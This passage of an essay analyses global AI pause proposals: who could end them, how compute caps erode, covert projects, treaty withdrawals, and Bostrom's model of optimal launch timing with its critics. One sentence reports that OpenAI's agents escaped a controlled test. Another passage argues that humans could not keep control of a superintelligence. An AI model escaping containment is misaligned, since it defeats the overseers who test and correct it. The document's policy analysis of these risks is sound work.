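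The scheme removes one reason to hide a bad result. A company that pauses alone falls behind, but it loses less if its rivals have to pause too. Its rivals lose more, however, especially from false alarms. Suppose five developers each test four models a year, and each test has a 2% chance of wrongly finding a dangerous capability. The chance of at least one unnecessary industry-wide pause in a year is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Developers who expected this would press for easier tests.

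Competition law is another obstacle, as Alaga and Schuett recognise, because rivals who agree to stop developing a product may be breaking it. A legal duty to pause would largely avoid this problem. It would also take the decision about whether to resume away from the companies, which is probably an improvement because they would lose money every day they waited.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, relies on national safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of the institutes would oversee the audits and have the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

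Under this proposal, development continues until an institute objects, whereas under the MIRI agreement it stays halted until the council agrees to resume. The difference reflects how much each group trusts testing. Scholefield, Martin and Barten think auditors could catch a dangerous project in time. Scher and colleagues doubt it, so they would stop development well before that point.

Safety institutes have an advantage over diplomats, because some of them have already tested companies' models and employ people who understand the results. They are weaker on independence. In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities. If a government can do this, it can probably also influence its institute's opinion on whether to resume. A network of institutes would protect against pressure from one government, but if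 it could act only by unanimity, any single institute could block a pause or prevent one from ending.

### A monopoly over superintelligence

Whoever can lift a ban may also be able to decide who builds superintelligence first. If a council exempted one project from the ban, nobody else could lawfully compete with it. If that project succeeded, whoever controlled it might become too powerful to challenge. The council would then have decided who governs the world, although its members were chosen to judge whether a technology was safe.

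*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a related reason for opposing a global pause even if governments could achieve one. It argues that the institutions needed to enforce the pause would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny". Somebody would hold that enforcement power throughout the pause, whereas the monopoly problem arises at the end. A weakly enforced pause might avoid the risk of tyranny, but it would probably collapse before anyone could lift it.

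Scher and colleagues accept that people could abuse parts of the agreement they propose, such as the tracking of researchers and the concentration of chips in monitored buildings. But they think the present course is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They argue that a halt would give the world time to set up better institutions. They also suggest safeguards, including narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries.

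This is a good reply to someone who prefers the present race, but it doesn't show that the council could safely be trusted with the later decision. The mutual veto protects the United States and China from each other, but other countries would have no such protection if the two acted together. A commenter on *Shut It Down vs Controlled Takeoff* hoped for a treaty under which very few teams, probably one American and one Chinese, would continue while everyone else stopped. Under this treaty, the two countries would roughly split the gains and share generously with the rest of the world, which would have to trust them to do so.

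Other members would also know much less than the United States and China, which receive all of the technical body's information under the MIRI agreement. The body keeps the details of its tests on new models secret by default, though the Director-General can release them if that may be needed to reduce the chance of extinction. If the council announced that a superintelligence project was safe, other members might therefore be unable to check.

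Drafters could reduce the danger by dividing the powers. The United States and China could keep the right to tighten limits quickly, while a decision to permit superintelligence would require a wider group of countries to agree. Outside experts could have a right to see the evidence, and people who worked on a project could be barred from helping to certify it. Each safeguard would make a monopoly harder to abuse, but most would also add people who could block a restart, and so raise the chance that superintelligence is abandoned by default. That trade makes sense only for someone who fears tyranny more than a permanent halt.

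### Who has the authority now

As of December 2026, no international body has the authority to end a global pause, because governments have not agreed to one. The MIRI agreement is a draft, and Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for it did not yet exist. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is also a proposal, and the regulator proposed by Sanders and Casar would exist only if Congress passed their bill.

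The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. As far as is publicly known, it has produced neither an agreed limit on training nor a body that could impose one. Scher and colleagues' scenario has six stages. In the first two, the two governments make early contacts, exchanging information and setting up secure channels between officials. They negotiate limits only in the third stage, and a council with power over those limits comes in the fourth.

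For now, companies decide when their own pauses end, as Anthropic will when its delay runs out in January. Some AI company employees want governments to be able to do more. Larsen and his colleagues discuss a 2026 open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development.

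## How a pause weakens while it lasts

A pause may collapse before the people with the authority to end it have decided whether to do so. A pause on training holds only while dangerous systems are expensive to build, inspectors can find the chips, and governments keep to the agreement. Better methods and cheaper chips reduce the cost, secret projects evade the inspectors, and governments sometimes withdraw. If this goes far enough, development restarts even though nobody has determined that it is safe.

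### Better training methods

Methods keep improving under a fixed compute cap, so Finke does not expect one to stop AI progress, even if it is lower than what developers commonly use. Scher and colleagues similarly say that by the time governments adopted their draft, models trained at its cap would be more capable, "potentially much more", than models of that size in 2025.

Suppose the largest training run before a pause used 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and the pause caps new runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, as the MIRI agreement would. The old run used 500 times as much compute as the cap allows. If training methods become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a run at the cap is as good as a run *g*ᵗ times larger was when the pause began. It matches the old run when *g*ᵗ = 500, which takes *t* = ln 500 ÷ ln *g* years.

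| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until a capped run matches the old one |
|---|---|
| Sixfold | 3.5 |
| Threefold | 5.7 |
| 1.3-fold, if governments also restrict research | About 24 |

A threefold improvement a year is close to published estimates. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation a language model needs for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year, so the capped run would catch up after 3.7 to 10.5 years. In 2023, Barnett used a similar and also very uncertain estimate for computer vision, a halving every nine months. Both estimates come from models built before 2024, and the pace may have changed since. The 1.3 figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured how much a ban on some research would slow progress.

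Much of this progress may depend on large-scale computing. Some methods save a larger share of the computation in bigger models, and researchers often need big experiments to find out whether a method works. A participant in the online discussion of AI 2040 estimated that about 90% of the progress depends on scale. If only a tenth of the threefold annual gain (in logarithms) carried over to runs below the cap, methods would improve 1.12-fold a year, and the capped run would need 57 years to catch up. The 90% is one person's estimate, but if it is roughly right, a cap would remain effective much longer than the usual estimates suggest.

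The opposite could also happen if somebody discovered a learning method so efficient that modest hardware was enough. A reply on behalf of the AI 2040 team, in the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), calls such discoveries rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. Still, the brain shows roughly what is possible. If it performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. Barnett concluded that developers could eventually train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount the MIRI agreement would allow under supervision.

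Drafters could lower the cap as methods improve, as Yudkowsky proposed. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds annually. After a little over four years it would reach 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100 chips can perform in a week. Inspectors used to watching giant data centres would then have to find machines that fit in a cupboard. Finke suggests limiting what AI systems can do instead, for example by banning any that can copy themselves without help. Such a limit would not need lowering, but nobody has yet defined one precisely enough to stop a determined developer from getting around it.

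### Compute overhang and cheaper chips

The compute overhang that builds up during a pause includes better methods as well as spare chips, and developers can use all of it on the day the pause ends.

Take a five-year pause with threefold gains and no new chips at all.

1. On the last day of the cap, developers may use 10²⁴ FLOP with methods that are 243 times better (3⁵). That is worth 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP by the standards of five years earlier.
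2. On the next day, they may repeat the old run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP with the same improved methods. That is worth 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP by the old standards.
3. The new run is therefore worth 243 times the largest run before the pause, and 500 times the best run that was legal a day earlier.

Chips would probably improve too. Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the price of a given amount of computation falls by 30% a year. At that rate, the same money buys six times as much computation after five years. Together with the better methods, this would make a developer's old budget go about 1,400 times as far.

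Barnett worried that everyone can see this jump coming. Each year of waiting makes the jump larger, which gives a cautious council another reason to wait. A pause could therefore become harder to end even if alignment research were going well.

The council could raise the cap gradually, as Finke assumes, rather than all at once. If it doubled the cap every six months, the cap would return to its old level of 5×10²⁶ FLOP after about four and a half years. But methods would keep improving, so effective growth would be twelvefold a year rather than fourfold. To keep effective growth at fourfold a year, the council could raise the cap by only a third each year, and returning to the old level would take almost 22 years.

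Slow increases therefore answer Barnett's objection if the council is patient and still in control. They don't help if the pause collapses without anyone deciding to end it. The overhang is most dangerous in that case, because developers would use all of it at once.

Drafters can choose whether chips or better methods accumulate during a pause. A compute cap without research limits leaves methods free to improve. AI 2040 instead proposes slowing the improvement of methods and letting the number of chips grow, because methods leak to secret projects far more easily than chips do. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that this creates "dry tinder", according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. If the deal broke down, governments could quickly turn all those chips to the research that the deal had held back. AI 2040 relies partly on deterrence, which it calls "mutually assured compute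 destruction". That might work between two governments that both expect to lose from a breakdown, but it makes the end of the pause depend on the same kind of threat that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other.

Some readers of AI 2040 would rather dismantle chip factories and many of the existing chips. This would shrink the overhang and slow any restart. But it would also make a secret stockpile more valuable, because the rest of the world would have less computing power to respond with.

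As hardware gets cheaper, inspectors also have to watch more people. Alexander reports AI 2040's estimate that training one leading model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and personal computers. No government could do that secretly today. The largest training run so far on scattered machines reached about 0.1% of the scale of leading models, and even that used specialised AI chips. But if methods improved threefold a year, a model of today's quality would need only 0.02–0.04% of those devices after five years. AI 2040 suggests taxing ordinary devices or redesigning their chips if world production approaches twice its current level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at present growth rates.

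### Hidden projects

A government could also sign a pause and break it in secret. No country has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but Finke notes that Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, admitted to a violation. The convention has no inspectors, so it is a weak guide to an AI agreement that would have many.

AI chips are easier to trace than germs. Only a few companies design the best ones, and only a few factories can make them. Most end up in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who wrote a small part of AI 2040, reports its estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips from sales records and other evidence. Rodriguez and Cox, in their notes to a podcast about AI 2040, estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare.

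AI 2040's supplement on covert projects estimates that if China started diverting chips a year before the deal and did it well, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that the United States also enforces the deal competently.

Even a small share can be a lot of chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, cites news reports that smugglers took tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips to China in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled an order for servers with 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. Those chips could do enough computation in five days to reach the MIRI agreement's cap. A hundred thousand H100s could complete a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP in eight weeks, if somebody could power and connect them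 unnoticed. The export controls had no inspectors in China to look for smuggled chips, so a joint agreement should work better, though a government that wanted to cheat would help the smugglers.

Building superintelligence would take more than one forbidden training run, however. Developers need many experiments along the way, and a secret project would have few chips for them. Alexander reports AI 2040's estimate that such a project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. According to the reply in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, it would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. If progress depended on computing power alone, a year's work at one of those companies would take the secret project about 30 years. Leaked or published methods would shorten this, perhaps by a lot, since AI 2040 would require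 companies to publish their research.

The same reply gives a chance of around 10% that a secret project builds AI better than top human experts by 2040 undetected, and about 50% that the deal itself dissolves or seriously weakens by then. These figures come from the people who designed the deal, and they acknowledge substantial uncertainty about covert projects. But they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the second figure, and it suggests that secret cheating threatens a pause less than governments that openly stop cooperating.

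### States that withdraw

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972 to limit defences against nuclear missiles. It had no end date, but it allowed withdrawal on the same "extraordinary events" ground as the MIRI agreement. The United States left in 2002. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and smaller hostile states, as Finke recounts. A change in the American government's assessment of other threats was enough to end the treaty, without any cheating by Russia. The same could easily happen to an AI agreement if a third country began to catch up.

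The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires three months' notice to withdraw. North Korea gave notice in 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

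The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, ended for all its members because one of them, Japan, gave notice in December 1934. The treaty expired two years later, on the earliest date its terms allowed. Several members had already broken or evaded its limits.

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without either country formally withdrawing. It ran for ten years from 2011 and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments agreed on shortly before it would have lapsed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and accused the United States of violations. The expiry date followed from a sunset clause written long before anyone knew what relations between the two countries would be like in 2026.

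These failures are prominent, so they make treaties seem to break down more often than they do. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, and the NPT has lost only one of about 190 members. An AI pause might be more fragile, because a single country that left could develop the technology the others had given up. Members can also stop cooperating without leaving. Under the Paris climate agreement, governments had to submit new emission plans by February 2025, but Finke notes that only 57 of 194 had done so by September.

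The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* delays superintelligence by only ten years, from 2030 to 2040, and Alexander gives the likely breakdown of the deal as the biggest reason not to go more slowly. *AI 2040* gives the deal a 50% chance of failing. If that estimate covers those ten years, the risk is about 6.7% a year. At a constant rate, a 20-year pause would survive 25% of the time and a 30-year pause 12.5%. The risk might well fall as the parties came to trust each other, or rise as the rewards for cheating grew.

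#### How much warning

A notice period gives the other parties time to respond to a withdrawal, but it also delays a country that has a good reason to leave. Finke recommends a four-month notice period for an AI agreement. He imagines a country outside the agreement that was far behind but has now obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and has just started building a data centre for them.

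The signatories should be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead of an outsider that starts building a data centre. The fastest plan for a very large one, of about one gigawatt, takes 12 months. But one company finished a smaller facility for leading AI models in about four months, so the outsider might need no longer than that. A four-month notice period would be fairly short, since only about 28% of 86 international agreements that Finke cites have a shorter one.

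His reasoning depends on how high the cap is. He assumes it is about as much computing power as one American data centre contributes to a leading training run. Under the MIRI agreement's much lower cap, an outsider could match the signatories with a few racks of chips, without building anything large. By the same logic, the notice period would have to be a few weeks or less, but the MIRI agreement requires 12 months.

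Finke also considers withdrawal from the perspective of a country that wants to leave in self-defence, but a country with the worst intentions would get the same terms. If the United States or China gave notice, it would already have the data centres and years of better methods that nobody had yet used at full scale. The other government would have four months to persuade it to stay or prepare to race it. The MIRI agreement's stricter exit terms would protect other countries better, if anyone could enforce them.

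Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop advanced AI. He thinks the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful, and that the exits from the ABM Treaty and the NPT caused disputes. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China held back, the next country would catch up, probably within a couple of years. So the clause is hard to avoid until nearly every country that could build advanced AI has joined.

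### How much policing a long pause needs

Barnett argued that a pause of more than a few decades would probably need a global police state, largely because countries could gain so much by breaking it. He thought a country that did so might become richer than the rest of the world combined within ten years, so voluntary cooperation would not last. He compared such countries to tax havens, which survive even though most governments would gain from closing them. Governments would also have to control ideas, because researchers can discover better methods with small experiments and publish them online. Barnett feared that the resulting distrust and corruption could outlast the pause, much as communist rule had lasting effects on politics in eastern Germany.

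The tax comparison is weak as long as advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, because a small country can become a tax haven by passing a law but cannot make its own H100s. Alexander argues that AI 2040's rules resemble those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and most other people would hardly notice. He estimates that the regulatory burden on the chip industry would rise from about the middle of American industries to the top 5%. In January 2026 the Trump administration had already started requiring chipmakers to check who their customers were and how securely those customers kept their chips. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of monitoring equipment at 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

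Alexander admits that some freedoms would suffer. AI 2040 would ban training new open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) after 2030. The comparison with medicines is only partly reassuring, because governments tolerate a steady leak of Xanax onto the black market, while a leak of superintelligence could be fatal.

Alexander and Barnett are also talking about different lengths of time. Alexander defends rules for a deal lasting a decade or two. He writes in *Introducing Plan A* that stopping technical progress entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or slower growth across the economy. He thinks the two governments could no longer check on each other once a university's equipment was enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers.

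When that happens depends on what governments restrict. Barnett put the price of 10²⁴ FLOP at about $1 million in 2023. At that price, a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $500 million. Suppose policing becomes intrusive once a small group can get the same result for $100,000, which is 5,000 times less.

- If methods improve threefold a year and chips get 30% cheaper, this takes 6 years.
- If research restrictions hold the improvement in methods to 1.3-fold and chips still get 30% cheaper, it takes 14 years.
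- If methods improve 1.3-fold and chips do not get cheaper, it takes 32 years.

Nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous. If the level were 1,000 times higher, the first case would take about 5 years longer and the last about 26 years longer. Barnett's claim is therefore too strong for a pause of ten years or so, but plausible for one of fifty. For pauses between those lengths, governments can delay intrusive policing of individuals only by restricting research and chipmaking early. Barnett's worry about free speech is hardest to dismiss for the restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues would restrict only research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Those rules would affect far fewer people than general surveillance, but the state would still forbid some mathematicians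 and programmers to publish certain ideas.

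## How long waiting is worth its cost

Even if governments could police a pause for decades, people would go on dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Whether abandonment by default would be a disaster, acceptable or right depends largely on how much harm waiting would do. People disagree about this partly because they expect different things from superintelligence, and partly because they count different people. Some focus on people alive now, such as an 80-year-old with cancer who won't live to see a cure in 2080, while others also count the people who would never be born if a rushed launch killed everybody in 2030.

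Nick Bostrom is a philosopher best known for arguing that future generations matter enormously, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out the best time to launch a superintelligence if only people now alive count. He compares a launch to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. In the paper's LessWrong discussion, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only people now alive is the correct moral view, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view.

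### Launch now or never

The simplest version of the model compares launching at once with never launching. Without a launch, the average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. The launch fails with probability *x*, and failure kills everyone immediately.

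1. Launching gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years.
2. Never launching gives them 40.
3. Launching gives more if 1 − *x* is greater than 40/1,400, or 2.9%, so *x* must be below about 97%.

The general rule also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be yearly mortality before the launch and *m*₁ yearly mortality after it, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. At constant mortality, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so launching is better if

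*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and no change in quality of life, the limit is again 97%. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%.

The limit depends mostly on the assumption that people would live another 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment, and a commenter on LessWrong asked what would happen if only billionaires did. If one person in ten lived another 1,400 years and the rest lived only their remaining 40, the limit would be 77%. If one in a hundred did, it would be 25%.

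Bostrom told his critics that he does not call a 97% risk acceptable. The figure shows only the risk at which average life expectancy stops rising, and he adds other considerations later in the paper. One of them is discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future. The 97% limit values a year of life in the 33rd century as much as next year. If each year instead counts for 3% less than the one before, the limit falls to 44%.

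### When to stop waiting

Safety research could make a later launch less dangerous, so people could also choose to wait. Suppose the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year. After *t* years it is *p* = *p*₀e^(−*kt*), where *k* is the continuous rate of decline. A fall of 10% a year means *k* = −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105.

1. A person alive today survives until year *t* with probability e^(−*m*₀*t*).
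2. That person's expected remaining life is (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*)/*m*₁. The first part is the time before the launch, and the second is the time after it.
3. For someone still alive in year *t*, waiting slightly longer brings ordinary life at a rate of 1 year per year, plus *kp*/*m*₁ years because the launch becomes safer. It costs *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years, because the person may die before the launch.
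4. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gain equals the cost, so *m*₁ + *kp* = *m*₀(1 − *p*).
5. Solving for *p* gives the risk at which to launch: *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*).

If the risk is already below that level, the best time to launch is now. A worked example uses a starting risk of 50% and the same mortality figures as before.

| Risk falls each year by | *k* | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
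|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 69% | None |
| 10% | 0.105 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 0.693 | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

The rule matches the formula in Bostrom's Appendix A, and the waits match his table. (That table has one misprint, which a commenter found. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

The best wait is short when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. In the 10% case, waiting 9.4 years raises the average person's expected remaining life from 700 years to 910. About a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch, and the launch would still have a 19% chance of killing everyone else. A wait of about 28 years would leave the average person no better off than an immediate launch at 50% risk.

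Under the same rule, people of different ages might disagree. In the 10% case, someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and are less able to wait. An opposing idea is that a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life, which would favour the young and a later launch. Bostrom rejects this because old age would no longer mean illness and decline if a superintelligence could restore people's health.

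### How much the assumptions matter

Bostrom repeats the calculation with other ways of valuing extra years. For a starting risk of 50%, he gets these waits:

| How people value extra years | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
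| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| The same, and each extra year adds a little less than the last | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

These choices matter a great deal if the risk falls by only 1% a year, but hardly at all if it halves every year. People who expect alignment to be hard therefore get the least guidance from the model, since their answer could range from no wait to 29 years. Nobody knows the actual rate, because researchers have no agreed way to measure safety progress.

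The best length of wait also depends on what medicine can do without superintelligence. If doctors could soon slow ageing, fewer people would die during a pause. In Bostrom's example, the rate of age-related decline falls by 90% within five years, and a 50-year wait would then do people about as much harm as a wait of less than ten years does now. A commenter complained that Bostrom examines safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The complaint is fair, because Bostrom himself says a breakthrough could push the best launch date back considerably.

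### A short pause at the last moment

Later in the paper, Bostrom drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, before anyone puts it into wide use. In his scenarios, the risk from that point falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5 or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that.

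Under these assumptions, the best pause begins when the system is ready and lasts months or a few years. If the system is ready now and has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and work in the third stage cuts that risk by only 5% a year, the best pause is 1.3 years, which still leaves a 26% risk at launch. No pause in his eight main scenarios is longer than 6.3 years. Many last exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points where he assumed that progress slows, so the lengths largely reflect his assumptions.

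If people can also choose how fast to develop the system, hurrying is often best because it brings the productive final stage closer. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, a halt at today's level of ability would come too early.

The advice assumes that a dangerous system does no harm until somebody launches it. But OpenAI's agents have already escaped a controlled test, and a superintelligence would presumably be harder to contain. If the system could cause a catastrophe while researchers were still studying it, building it early would be much riskier than in the model.

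Bostrom also considers the case where researchers can test the system as they improve it. Instead of fixing a launch date, they launch earlier if the results are good and later if they are bad. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people stop waiting once a system looks safe enough. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

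### Pauses that do harm, or never end

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it. An exemption for national security could move development into the military, with less openness and perhaps worse safety work. A recession caused by the pause could make people more hostile to each other.

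Bostrom also warns that a short moratorium could turn into a "de facto permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without ever making it permanent. People might keep putting off the decision to resume, like a swimmer who means to get into cold water, because an immediate danger looms larger than a distant one. Or the people in charge might always be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. By then, others of the same age would have replaced them and would have the same reasons. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but it might not if one actor dominated or an international body had wide discretion over timing. The council in the MIRI agreement would have that kind of discretion.

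If the recommended wait is three years today, it would be two years next year, because the risk would be lower by then and the model's rule is to launch when the risk reaches a fixed level. A commenter thought the model led to endless delay, since the average person next year would still have 40 years left and the recommended wait would seem to be three years again.

The risk level at which it makes sense to launch falls if people start living longer. Suppose the actual risk falls by 10% a year, and medicine doubles the average remaining life to 80 years during the pause. The level at which to launch then drops from 19% to 10%, which adds almost six years to the wait. Medical progress could therefore give each generation a sensible reason to extend a pause.

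According to Bostrom, the risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. A leading company can pause for safety work only until a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence. He thinks the risk is greatest under a tightly enforced global ban, because development could not continue anywhere. Earlier moratoria fit this view, since organised opposition often helped make them last. But tight global enforcement also makes a ban hard to evade.

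### What critics say

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician who names Bostrom as one of the main influences on his thinking about AI, was shocked by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of setting up a way to evade criticism. He argues that readers will take the paper as a case for rushing, and that Bostrom can reply that he only calculated what one moral view implies. The paper does say that it supports no particular policy, but it also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without qualification. A commenter on LessWrong found that hard to reconcile with a merely conditional argument.

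The focus on existing people is not entirely new. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, he had already observed that existing people's interests favour speed.

A stronger objection is that the model misdescribes what people want. Jan Kulveit pointed out on LessWrong that people want more than long, pleasant lives; they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answers that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents'. But that answer covers only relatives who are already alive. Some people alive now also want humanity to continue after they die, and the model leaves that preference out.

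Another commenter tested how much this preference would matter. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for existing people is eight months, which gives them an expected 1,120 years of life. If they gave up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%. Giving up a tenth also delayed every launch in Bostrom's basic table by at least four years, although the delay doesn't reduce the risk where safety research makes no progress. Even a modest concern for the future therefore outweighs the case for rushing.

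The model also treats death as the worst outcome. Some commenters feared that a badly aligned superintelligence, or one that obeyed a few powerful people, could keep everyone else in misery. If one failure in ten left everyone with 1,400 years as bad as the model's other years are good, the go/no-go limit would fall from 97% to 88%. If every failure did this, the limit would be 49%.

Haggstrom's last objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. Replying to a similar complaint on LessWrong, Bostrom said that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is true, but a calculation of what benefits people cannot replace their permission to risk their lives. The same principle counts against abandoning superintelligence by default, since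 nobody would have asked the public whether to give up the possible cures.

### If future generations count

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that a civilisation spread across the stars could contain so many people that even a short delay in reaching that stage would prevent an immense number of lives. But extinction would prevent all of them, so he concluded that lowering its risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

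No pause could last that long, and waiting has dangers of its own, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the one-off danger of launching against this background risk. If the background risk is *h* a year and a successful launch removes it, the chance of a long future is e^(−*ht*)(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* = *h*/(*h* + *k*). This is the same rule as for existing people, except that the yearly chance that civilisation ends replaces the yearly chance that a person dies, and mortality after the launch is zero.

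In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by unaligned AI at one in ten. That leaves about 0.07% a year for all other causes. If we round this up to *h* = 0.1% and assume a starting risk of 50%, the waits are much longer.

| Risk falls each year by | Wait if only people now alive count | Wait if all future generations count |
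|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 170 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |

So people who agree on every fact about AI could still want pauses as different as 9 and 38 years. Those who count future generations would also demand far more safety. In the 10% case, they would launch only once the risk had fallen below 1%. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors would accept more risk.

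Ord's own plan is slower and has a different purpose. He wants humanity first to reduce all existential risks to a low level and keep them there. People could then take as long as they need, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. He calls this period the long reflection. Launching a superintelligence could well be irreversible, so it makes sense to think first. But a pause that governments struggle to enforce would not provide the safety Ord's plan requires, and it might collapse long before people had finished thinking.

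If future generations count, a long delay would lose little, but never building superintelligence would lose a great deal. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom classed permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops its full technological abilities, as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. If civilisation faced a background risk of ending of 0.1% a year, it would last another 1,000 years on average. If superintelligence were the only way to remove that risk, never building it would forfeit nearly everything that could have come later. The loss would be much smaller if people could make the world safe by other means.

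Some philosophers object to this view because they deny that creating additional happy people is a benefit. If they are right, people who are never born lose nothing. Haggstrom cares about future generations but is wary of taking such large numbers literally. In 2016 he wrote that he was extremely uneasy about politicians being guided by an earlier calculation of Bostrom's, which assigned enormous value to tiny reductions in existential risk. He now says the same of the 2026 paper.

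### The case for never building it

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues that some AI systems should not be built, chiefly those that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that people could not keep control of such a system once it far surpassed them, and would end up handing it power even if they had built it to help them. More alignment research would not fully answer this objection, because an AI that people cannot overrule would be in charge even if it were kind. Aguirre wants developers to build powerful tools instead, including tools for medical research.

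The acceptable risk then depends largely on how much tools alone could extend life. If they doubled the average remaining life to 80 years, Bostrom's basic limit would fall only from 97% to 94%, but with a 3% discount rate it would fall from 44% to 28%. If tools could give people 1,400 good years, superintelligence would add nothing in the model, and no risk would be worth taking. Several commenters on LessWrong thought Bostrom had overlooked such alternatives, including better reasoning tools and research into raising human intelligence.

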